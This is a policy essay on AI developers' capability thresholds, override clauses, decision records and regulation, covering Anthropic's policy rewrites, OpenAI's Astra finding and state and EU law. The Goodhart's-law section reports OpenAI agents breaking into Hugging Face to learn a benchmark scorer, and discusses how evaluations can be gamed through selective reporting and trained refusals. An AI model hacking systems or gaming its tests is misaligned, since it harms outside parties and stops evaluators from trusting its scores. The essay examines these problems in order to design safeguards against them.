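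The pressure would then shift to how two phrases are interpreted, "much more capable" and "safety work". Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that, under Anthropic's version, safety work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. But a better method for making a model follow instructions is useful for safety and also makes the next model more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. The post makes a similar complaint about the company's training delay, because no outsider ever saw the original start date. An evaluator inside the company could check both the classification of the work and the original date if the policy assigned her that job.

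The delay a waiting period would cause is uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible. Four months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also called the proposed periods "too fast", Common Dreams reports.

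Most of the proposal's value therefore lies in the agency's power to extend the wait. A statute would have to specify the grounds for an extension, how long it may last, and what happens if the agency has too little evidence on the last day. If the wait lapses, a developer gains by delivering its test results late. The law could prevent this by starting the wait only when the agency has received them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more fundamentally to case-by-case regulation, as Common Dreams also reported. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If the agency had to publish its reasons for not extending the wait, the public could at least see how little it knew.

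### A model clause and two invented overrides

The following clause is invented. It suits a developer whose trigger rule leads to a hold on release, and its time limits are guesses that a real developer should adjust.

1. The rule's finding stands, and its line stays where it is, even when an official overrides the consequence.
2. The head of safety, the head of security and the outside evaluator may each impose a hold or stricter safeguards for up to 60 days. Whoever does so sends written reasons to the board within five working days.
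3. Only the head of safety may relax what the rule requires. She must rely on a specific, checkable fact that the rule does not take into account. Cost, competition and general confidence in the model are not grounds.
4. Her override takes effect only when the outside evaluator has seen the evidence and countersigned. If the evaluator has not replied within ten working days, the answer is no.
5. Her reasons state the fact, the evidence for it, the safeguards that will apply instead, and the result that would end the override.
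6. The override lapses after 60 days or at the next test, whichever comes first. She may renew it once.
7. The company publishes the fact, direction and ground of every override within five working days. It files the full reasons with the regulator and may black out passages in the public copy.

Take the earlier invented developer, which holds a release when a model completes at least 60 per cent of its 200 backlog tasks. Its new model completes 124, or 62 per cent, and the finding is "reached". An engineer then discovers that the solutions to 60 of the tasks were in the training data. The policy does not let anyone swap tasks after a test, so the head of safety writes to the evaluator:

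> The model had seen the answers to 60 of the 200 tasks and solved 57 of them. It solved 67 of the other 140. We replaced the 60 with unused tasks drawn at random from the same backlog, and it solved 30 of the replacements. The corrected score is 97 out of 200, or 48.5 per cent. I attach the matching files and all logs. I propose to release the model for 60 days under its current safeguards, with weekly monitoring reports to you. If it completes more than 55 per cent of a further 100 tasks of your choice, I will restore the hold.

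This is adequate. The evaluator can check the leak without relying on anyone's opinion of the model. The corrected score is also clear, since a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would score that low less than once in a thousand tests. The replacement tasks were drawn at random, so the head of safety could not choose ones the model was likely to fail. She also names a result that would reverse her decision and lets someone else pick the tasks that could produce it.

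A year later another model scores 63 per cent, a week after a rival's launch. The head of safety signs a different letter, and the head of product countersigns it on the day of the release:

> Our most experienced researchers believe the score overstates what the model can do in practice. A competitor has released a comparable system, and our safeguards remain among the strongest in the industry. We therefore consider the risk acceptable and will keep the matter under review.

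The letter gives the evaluator nothing to check, because it does not identify any task on which the score is misleading. The rival's launch is not a permitted ground, and the drafters already knew how strong the safeguards were when they set the threshold. The person who most wants the release countersigned the letter, which says "under review" instead of giving an expiry date. The researchers may still be right about the model. If so, they should be able to list the tasks that overstate its capability and explain why, and the evaluator could have new tasks run within the ten days the clause allows.

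## How Anthropic and OpenAI decided in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each tightened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and neither gave up much by doing so. The decisions of 2026 were harder. In February Anthropic removed the automatic halt from its policy. On 1 September OpenAI found that its model Astra had reached its highest danger level for cyberattacks, and two days later it began a restricted release. In November Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The companies made all three decisions by judgement, but we can estimate what an explicit rule would have returned in each case.

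### Anthropic removes the halt

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a model that lacked the safeguards its capabilities required usually had to wait for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this rule with plans for Anthropic itself and stricter recommendations for the industry. It also introduced a roadmap of safety goals. These are not hard commitments, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them.

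The evidence behind the change came largely from biology. When it announced the new version, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave it as the first of three reasons for the rewrite. The others were a political climate hostile to regulation and safeguards that one company could hardly build alone.

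Ambiguous evidence is a poor reason to give up a commitment to halt, because a developer can decide beforehand how to treat doubt. Anthropic had already done so by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure. Its complaint was that it had hoped to use crossed thresholds to convince other companies and governments to act, and uncertain findings convince few people. That is a good reason to stop relying on thresholds to warn the world, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic should release a model.

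The third reason is much stronger. The policy's higher levels might have required security against the most capable governments. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes RAND's top security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. If a model had crossed a threshold that required such security, Anthropic would have had to halt for an unknown time, until a government stepped in, while its competitors continued.

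However, Anthropic says it recognised when it wrote the first policy in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped that by the time these were needed, governments would see the danger and help. A strict override clause would not allow the rule to be relaxed because of a fact its drafters already knew. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic learned that the help had not come, which is new information about governments rather than about the danger.

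Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this option, saying it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly rewriting the policy was better because outsiders could at least see and criticise the change.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, stressing that the views were his own, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", an image from the story of Ulysses that economists use for rules. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, Anthropic had never made a binding promise, though it had been easy to get the impression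 that it had.

This answers the charge that Anthropic acted outside its rules, but it makes the old policy look weaker. Anthropic says the policy succeeded as a "forcing function" because staff treated the safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and so built better filters against dangerous requests. That pressure depended on staff believing the promise, and they had less reason to hurry if they should have known all along that the company could withdraw it.

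The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among the critics who accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had made a similar accusation in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was getting close, and that these were still missing.

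The 2025 dispute is directly relevant to the 2026 one. Anthropic said when it explained the rewrite that its higher safety levels were "largely undefined" and that the safeguards for them might prove impossible. If it had defined ASL-4 on time, it would have learned earlier which safeguards it could not build, and outsiders could have argued over particular requirements instead of the whole halt. The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew something people had reasonably relied on, but their case is weaker if they mean that it broke the policy's text, which allowed amendments.

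The rewrite changed the rule rather than overriding it, since version 3.0 applied to every future model and had no expiry date. An override applies to one case, then expires and leaves the rule in force for the next. There was also no finding to override, because Anthropic had just ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. An explicit rule would therefore not have required Anthropic to do anything in February 2026 that it was not already doing.

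A formula would not have protected the halt either, because Anthropic could have deleted the formula. Under its procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which is when it published version 3.0. If the policy had required a year's notice for any loosening, the old halt would still have been in force in November 2026, when Anthropic found that it had met a threshold.

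### Anthropic finds that research has sped up

That threshold requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic had trouble saying what should double. Version 3.0 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When Anthropic clarified the wording in April, it acknowledged that readers could take this as a doubling of progress or of researchers' productivity. The table of contents of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold.

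Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR estimated that progress had risen only 1.9 times. If the threshold were based on productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before.

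Anthropic's published position changed quickly over the autumn, as the table shows. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. The prospectus is the document Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report on models up to 15 July | Leading indicators show an acceleration of less than 2 times |
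| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
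| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The September figure comes from thezvi, and Zinner compared the other documents. In the last of them, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

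The two November documents are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about how fast a company's models improve. But a threshold that covers both can easily cause confusion, because most of the policy's consequences depend on what a particular model can do.

### Whether a formula would have agreed

A cutoff at 2 would have given "not reached" in November, because METR's best estimate was 1.9. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. Anthropic's finding was therefore more cautious than the result of the simplest formula.

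But 1.9 describes the whole period since October 2025, and the policy does not specify over what period the company must observe the doubling. Suppose the pace rose in a straight line from 1 in October 2025 to $r$ a year later. The average over the year would be $(1+r)/2$, and setting this to 1.9 gives

$$r=2\times1.9-1=2.8 .$$

In that case the pace passed 2 after about 6.7 months, in the spring of 2026, but the average since October 2025 would reach 2 only after 13.3 months, in November 2026. A formula that used the average would have triggered more than six months late. If the pace instead jumped in October 2025 and then stayed level, the current average would be the same, but the pace would still be 1.9 and would never have reached 2.

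Evidence about individual models helps to choose between these paths. According to thezvi, the argument that there was one jump, when the first Mythos model appeared, and no other change of pace fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, though it can be made from the public models alone. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR identified three of these unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. An explicit rule would have to specify whether they count. They should, because a company does its research with its best model, whether or not customers can use it.

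The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace before October 2025, but the policy's baseline is progress made without significant help from AI. AI could plausibly have accounted for a tenth of the earlier pace, in which case the proper ratio would be $1.9/0.9$, or about 2.1, and the formula would return "reached".

The cause of the acceleration is less disputed than it was in the summer. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it considered its models a key factor in the faster trends that followed. By November, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Under the policy, a link between AI and the acceleration need only be plausible.

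In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November that the threshold was "already crossed". She relied only on METR's public findings because she had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, but relied on expectations. The wording therefore allowed two defensible ways to conclude that the threshold had been reached and at least one to conclude that it had not.

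Including expectations in the threshold makes sense, because a company that waits for benchmark scores will act late. But "expect" needs a date and a probability, since almost any developer whose progress is speeding up can expect a doubling eventually. A more explicit rule might apply when the central forecast of acceleration for the next twelve months exceeds a factor of 2, with the forecast written down before the model is tested and scored afterwards. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic had also redacted METR's material on forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the finding.

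### What the November finding set off

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment, but the public learned the result from a risk paragraph in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what drove the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

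Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, a power that readers of a risk report lack. This may help explain why Anthropic revised the prospectus paragraph containing the safety finding twice in fifteen days. METR's report, published between the two amendments, is at least as good an explanation.

The finding is weak evidence that officials will report a crossing when doing so would hurt the company, because reporting this one did Anthropic little harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, described the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would help to build better models, and noted the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Investors who accepted that plan would have had little reason for alarm on learning that it was working.

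Anthropic's plans for this threshold include security research, central logs and systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended. Anthropic also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders who earn rewards for reporting such flaws through its bug bounty programmes. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

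Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic had found the threshold met without naming any model that met it. Read literally, the policy therefore did not require an outside review, even though the evidence was the kind that an outsider should examine. The Trust can still request one, and METR had already reviewed the August report.

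The other consequence is that Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A finding based on future models might well satisfy the first condition. The second is almost impossible to meet when the leading American companies are only a few months apart, so the most serious finding in the policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

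The old binary rule would have required much more. Anthropic could not have deployed a model that needed the next level of safeguards until those safeguards were in place. But Anthropic had never fully defined them, so nobody could have said when the halt should end. To be workable, an explicit rule would have needed both a number for the speed-up and a list of safeguards that Anthropic could realistically complete.

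### OpenAI finds Astra Critical

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

For Astra, OpenAI's management, which has the final say, moved from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to a firm finding on 1 September. The company explained its reasons in a post at each stage, which gave outsiders more warning than Anthropic did when it moved from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days.

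The Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns break-ins to many well-protected systems, but it gives no numbers for "many" or "well-protected", so a formula would have to supply them. In a hypothetical formula, an outside body chooses 20 well-protected systems, and the threshold is a true success rate of 25 per cent. Suppose that by early August testers have tried the model on six of the systems and it has broken into one. Its measured success rate is 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 to 64 per cent. By the end of the month they have tried it on all 20 and it has broken into 12, which raises the measured rate to 60 per cent, with an interval from 36 to 81 per cent.

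| Burden of proof | After 1 of 6 | After 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Not reached | Reached |
| Proof of crossing | Not reached | Reached |
| Failure to rule it out | Reached | Reached |

OpenAI's two announcements fit this pattern: doubt came first, and more testing removed it. An explicit rule would probably have led to the same finding by September under any of the three burdens, but the choice of burden matters for the 25 days between the announcements. OpenAI has to protect a model during development at the Critical level, so a rule that treated doubt as crossing the threshold would have required the full safeguards from 7 August. The obligation should have begun then, because a needless month of tighter security would have done little harm compared with the theft of a model that could break into well-protected systems.

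A finding about Astra is also easier to check than one about Anthropic's future models, because Astra already exists and can be tested. Astra succeeded in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. This supports OpenAI's finding but does not prove it, because the test covered only one simulated network and the finding concerns many real ones.

A Critical finding does not forbid release if OpenAI considers the safeguards adequate, so for the restricted release from 3 September the company also had to decide whether the limits on access would keep the dangerous abilities away from attackers. Testing can show fairly conclusively that a model can break into a system. It is much harder to show that nobody will get past the safeguards, because a few weeks of failed attempts do not rule out a cleverer attempt later. An explicit rule would need a separate threshold for safeguards,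 such as the number of hours that skilled testers must spend without finding a way through. Without one, a company can apply its capability threshold strictly and still release the model after judging its own safeguards generously.

### A halt that no trigger required

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The policy did not require this delay, even after the research finding of 10 November, but Anthropic writes in it that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" and to improve its security and its models' alignment.

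Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Smaller research projects went on as before.

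The delay is some evidence against the view that competition always prevents a company from stopping. It also went further than Anthropic's recent statements suggested. thezvi had read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for other companies. It could afford to because it had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and a six-week delay costs far less than an indefinite halt.

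In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks companies can make the risks very small by building and testing their models carefully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If thezvi is right, what Anthropic must achieve before the delay ends matters more than how many weeks the delay lasts.

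Anthropic has not tied the end of the delay to a published test. Amodei promised to extend it if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the decision to the people who want to train the model. The number of security issues fixed is of little use to an outsider who doesn't know how many remain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

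He wants the law to be stricter. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds. If such a rule had been in force and had included the research threshold, the finding of 10 November would have stopped the next training run until someone other than Anthropic was satisfied with its safeguards.

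A voluntary halt also comes too late to change how people prepare. If Anthropic's teams had known a year earlier that a certain speed-up would stop the next training run, they would have had a reason to move staff and build the secure clusters in advance. Instead, the company did part of that work during the delay. It could still give its teams something to plan around by publishing which results would let training begin in January. One such result could be that an outside team has failed to steal a dummy set of model files from the new clusters within a fixed number of weeks.

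## Checking that the rule is followed and revising it

Outsiders struggled to check Anthropic's November finding because the company published little of its reasoning. A trigger rule makes checking easier, since anyone with the indicator values can work out the finding. But outsiders also have to know that nobody picked or altered the values to get a convenient answer. They need a record, completed before the developer decides on the release, of what the developer measured, what the rule returned and how the officials responded.

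### The decision record

In the invented override described earlier, a model scored 62 per cent, but the answers to 60 of the 200 tasks had leaked into its training data. The record of that decision might look like this.

| Date | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Rule in force | Version 4: 200 tasks, line at 60 per cent, hold on release |
| 2 February | Forecast | Officials expect a score of 50 to 58 per cent |
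| 4 May | Test plan | Model version, software, four weeks of elicitation, one scored run |
| 1 June | Indicator value | 124 of 200 tasks, or 62 per cent, with logs of every run |
| 1 June | Rule's output | "Reached" |
| 3 June | Determination | "Reached", with the names of the officials |
| 9 June | Override | Release for 60 days because of the leak; corrected score 48.5 per cent |
| 15 June | Countersignature | The outside evaluator approves |
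| 16 June | Release decision | Release under current safeguards, with weekly monitoring |

The record has separate entries for the rule's output and the determination. If they differ, somebody changed the finding instead of overriding its consequence, and an auditor can ask why. The developer should keep the same record when nobody overrides anything, because a release at 58 per cent also deserves review.

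A developer can prove the dates of its entries without publishing their contents. On the day it writes an entry, it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. An auditor who later receives the entry can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the entry is unaltered, but not that it is the only one. A dishonest developer could write one entry with the finding "reached" and another with "not reached", publish both hashes, and later produce whichever entry suited it. The entries therefore need consecutive numbers, and the auditor has to see all of them.

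The closest legal equivalent is the Model Report in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, and how it decided to proceed. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more. If a model cheated on a tenth of its attempts, five samples would include a cheated attempt only 41 per cent of the time, and a reader would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

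The developer must give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it files an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore see the full reasoning only after the release, so it needs proof of when the developer wrote that reasoning.

### Backtesting the rule

Before adopting a rule, drafters can backtest it by applying it to earlier models to see what result it would have given. They should settle the rule first and use the indicator values that officials had at the time, because later corrections would make the rule look better than it was. If they chose the cutoff or the weights to suit some of those models, only the results for the other models count as a test.

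METR's published task lengths allow a rough backtest of the invented 40-hour threshold with its line at 18 hours. The rule returns "not reached" for GPT-5 at 3 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3. Claude Mythos Preview is unclear, since METR could say only that it reached at least 16 hours. The first definite "reached" is GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours, in METR's November update, two months after OpenAI began releasing the model. The margin therefore gave no warning, when it should have given about four and a half months.

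This bad result is useful because it shows the downside of setting the threshold at 18 hours when the test was unreliable above 16 hours.

A good result is much less informative. Suppose a rule returned "not reached" for eight earlier models, and none of them caused any known harm. Even if all eight were harmless, the rule's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31 per cent at the usual level of confidence. Its miss rate could be anything, because the sample would contain no dangerous models, and even a rule that can never fire would pass the backtest.

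The eight models may not have been harmless either. Suppose officials thought that one of them had a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause visible harm within a year only 5 per cent of the time. After a year without harm, the probability that it was dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8}\approx0.19 .$$

The quiet year has lowered their estimate from 20 per cent to 19.

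Developers can learn faster by scoring their forecasts. The EU code requires them to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier (level of danger) that any of their models has reached. Anyone with access to the estimate can later compare it with what happened, without waiting for a disaster. The code also tells developers setting a safety margin to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. They can do that only if they have kept their old forecasts and first measurements.

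### Signs that the rule is failing

Some problems become visible only over several decisions. Each pattern below has an innocent explanation, so an auditor should treat it only as a reason to investigate.

| Pattern | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides all relax the rule | Officials favour release | The line is too low | Retest the released models with better elicitation |
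| Scores cluster just below the line | Testers stop trying, or retest until the model passes | The developer limits training to stay below | Compare the effort with that for models far from the line |
| A new test replaces one that gave a bad result | The developer is shopping for a test | The old test was faulty or saturated | Run both tests on the same model |
| The threshold changes shortly before a model would meet it | The developer is avoiding the finding | The old wording was unclear | Apply both wordings to the same evidence |
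| The rule never fires | The line is too high or elicitation is weak | The models are harmless | Test a model trained to have the dangerous ability |
| The rule always fires | The line is too low or the test too easy | Every new model is dangerous | Test an old, weak model |

If a rule erred equally often in both directions and the officials were impartial, the chance that seven overrides in a row would all relax it would be less than 1 per cent. But a rule with a safety margin is supposed to trigger early, so it is normal for somewhat more overrides to relax it than to tighten it. Overrides that all tighten the rule can also be a warning, as they were with the Basel buffer guide.

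Clustering is harder to establish. Suppose twelve scores fall between 57 and 63 per cent, and nine of them are below the line at 60. If scores in that range were equally likely to land on either side, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of nine or more landing below the line. Few developers will have even twelve results that close to a line, so a regulator would have to pool the records of several companies.

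Anthropic's April 2026 clarification of its AI research threshold is a real case of late rewording. It looks suspicious because the company would have been far past the threshold by the autumn had it kept the reading based on productivity. But a company trying to avoid the finding would be unlikely to do what Anthropic did seven months after the clarification, when it found that it had met the threshold even though METR's best estimate was still slightly below a doubling.

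### When the indicator becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a test score may stop tracking ability well once a lot depends on it.

In an extreme example from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, which documented the incident with Redwood Research, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the benchmark's scorer worked. The benchmark's designers wanted to measure how well models solved its problems, but a model can also raise its score by learning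 how the scorer works.

A company with a trigger rule has an incentive to report a low score, because a lower score lets it release the model. It can get one without falsifying anything. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent, a model's true success rate is 62 per cent, and the developer tests it on 200 fresh tasks. The score will fall below 60 about a quarter of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest result, the reported score will be below 60 about 77 per cent of the time and will average about 58. The decision record therefore has to state the number of scored runs in advance and include the logs of every run.

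A developer could also train a model to refuse the kind of task that appears in the test. The score would fall, but the ability might return as soon as somebody got round the refusals. Testers therefore need a version of the model without the refusals. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that evaluators under the EU code should have such a version where one exists and security permits, and that the code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release.

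Outsiders can't predict the finding unless the developer publishes the rule, but they don't need to see the tasks. The developer can publish the threshold, the scoring method and a few example tasks, then let an outside evaluator draw the real tasks from a secret pool. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of only checking the company's choices. This would protect the audit from gaming, but if an auditor changed the metric after training, teams could no longer prepare for the finding. The auditor of a trigger rule should therefore set the metric before training and leave the choice of tasks until later.

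### Override or revision

An override covers one model, while a revision such as Anthropic's version 3.0 covers every later one. A company in a hurry can easily confuse the two. Officials who renew an override for model after model have in effect revised the rule without having to defend the change. Rewriting the rule the week before a release works like an override for that release, except that it also applies to later models.

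A policy can keep overrides separate from revisions by making overrides quick to issue but temporary, and revisions slower to adopt but permanent. The terms below are a suggestion, and the time periods in them are guesses.

1. The developer reviews the rule every year on a fixed date. It also does so after a serious incident and after a third override on the same ground.
2. A revision that tightens the rule takes effect immediately. One that loosens it takes effect after six months' public notice.
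3. A looser rule applies only to models whose training begins after the notice period ends.
4. The notice lists what the old and new rules would have found for every earlier model.

The developer needs a test for whether a revision loosens the rule, because many revisions loosen it for some models and tighten it for others. The safest test is whether any set of indicator values that used to give "reached" would now give "not reached". For example, the invented AI research trigger fires at 0.60, and switching from its first set of weights to its second would raise the example model's score from 0.59 to 0.63. The same switch would lower the score of a model with values of 0.9 for tasks completed, 0.3 for task length and 0.4 for the staff estimate from 0.62 to 0.55. The change therefore counts as a loosening and needs six months' notice.

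The third term prevents a developer from changing the rule for a model already under test. The protection applies from the start of training because the team can often guess the score long before testing begins. If the developer announces a looser line on 1 March, the notice period ends on 1 September. A model that began training in July stays under the old line, even if the developer releases it in December.

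A long notice period keeps a bad rule in force while models improve. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold during a six-month notice period and eightfold during a year. Overrides can deal with the obvious mistakes in the meantime. The chairs whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter proposed a similar arrangement for that chapter. They suggested reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, and making emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare cases.

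### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety policy that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds. A developer is large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar, but the text introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) requires developers to describe their approach "in detail".

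Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of California's duties and adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) points out that the other two states have no equivalent audit requirement.

Developers sign the EU code voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, and those that decline, such as Meta, have to show compliance by other means. According to Kodama and Chen, the code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

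| | Thresholds | Safety margin | Following one's own policy | Changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Not required | Required; up to $1 million per violation | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, in detail | Not required | Required; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same |
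| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Not required | Required, with a yearly audit from 2028; penalties as in New York | The same |
| EU code | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Required, but the company chooses its size | Review any failures to follow it, with reasons, at least yearly | Record how and why; show the AI Office within five business days |

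The state laws give companies a reason to keep their policies vague, because they penalise a company for breaking its own policy but let it decide how precise that policy is. A state attorney general could easily prove that a company released a model that scored 62 per cent when the published threshold was 60. It would be much harder to prove that the company misjudged whether a model's help was "significant". A cautious lawyer would advise the company to leave the number out. New York's requirement for detail helps a little, and the EU code's requirement that tiers be measurable helps more, although a measurable tier still needs a rule for deciding doubtful cases.

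The EU code is also the only one of the four that requires a safety margin. The developer has to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that fail and improvements made after the test. It has to justify the margin in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least object to a bad calculation.

None of the four requires notice before a company loosens its policy. In the three states, the company can publish its justification up to 30 days after the change, and by then it may have released the model that prompted the change. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's law does not define a "material modification", so a company might argue that rewording a threshold is too small a change to require a justification. An override clause is legally useful to a company because releasing a model under the clause complies with its published policy, whereas ignoring the policy's rule breaks the law.

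The penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. New York had planned maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its policy. This ban probably matters more than the fines, because a company can no longer safely claim that it followed a rule when its records show otherwise.

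### What evaluators and auditors can see

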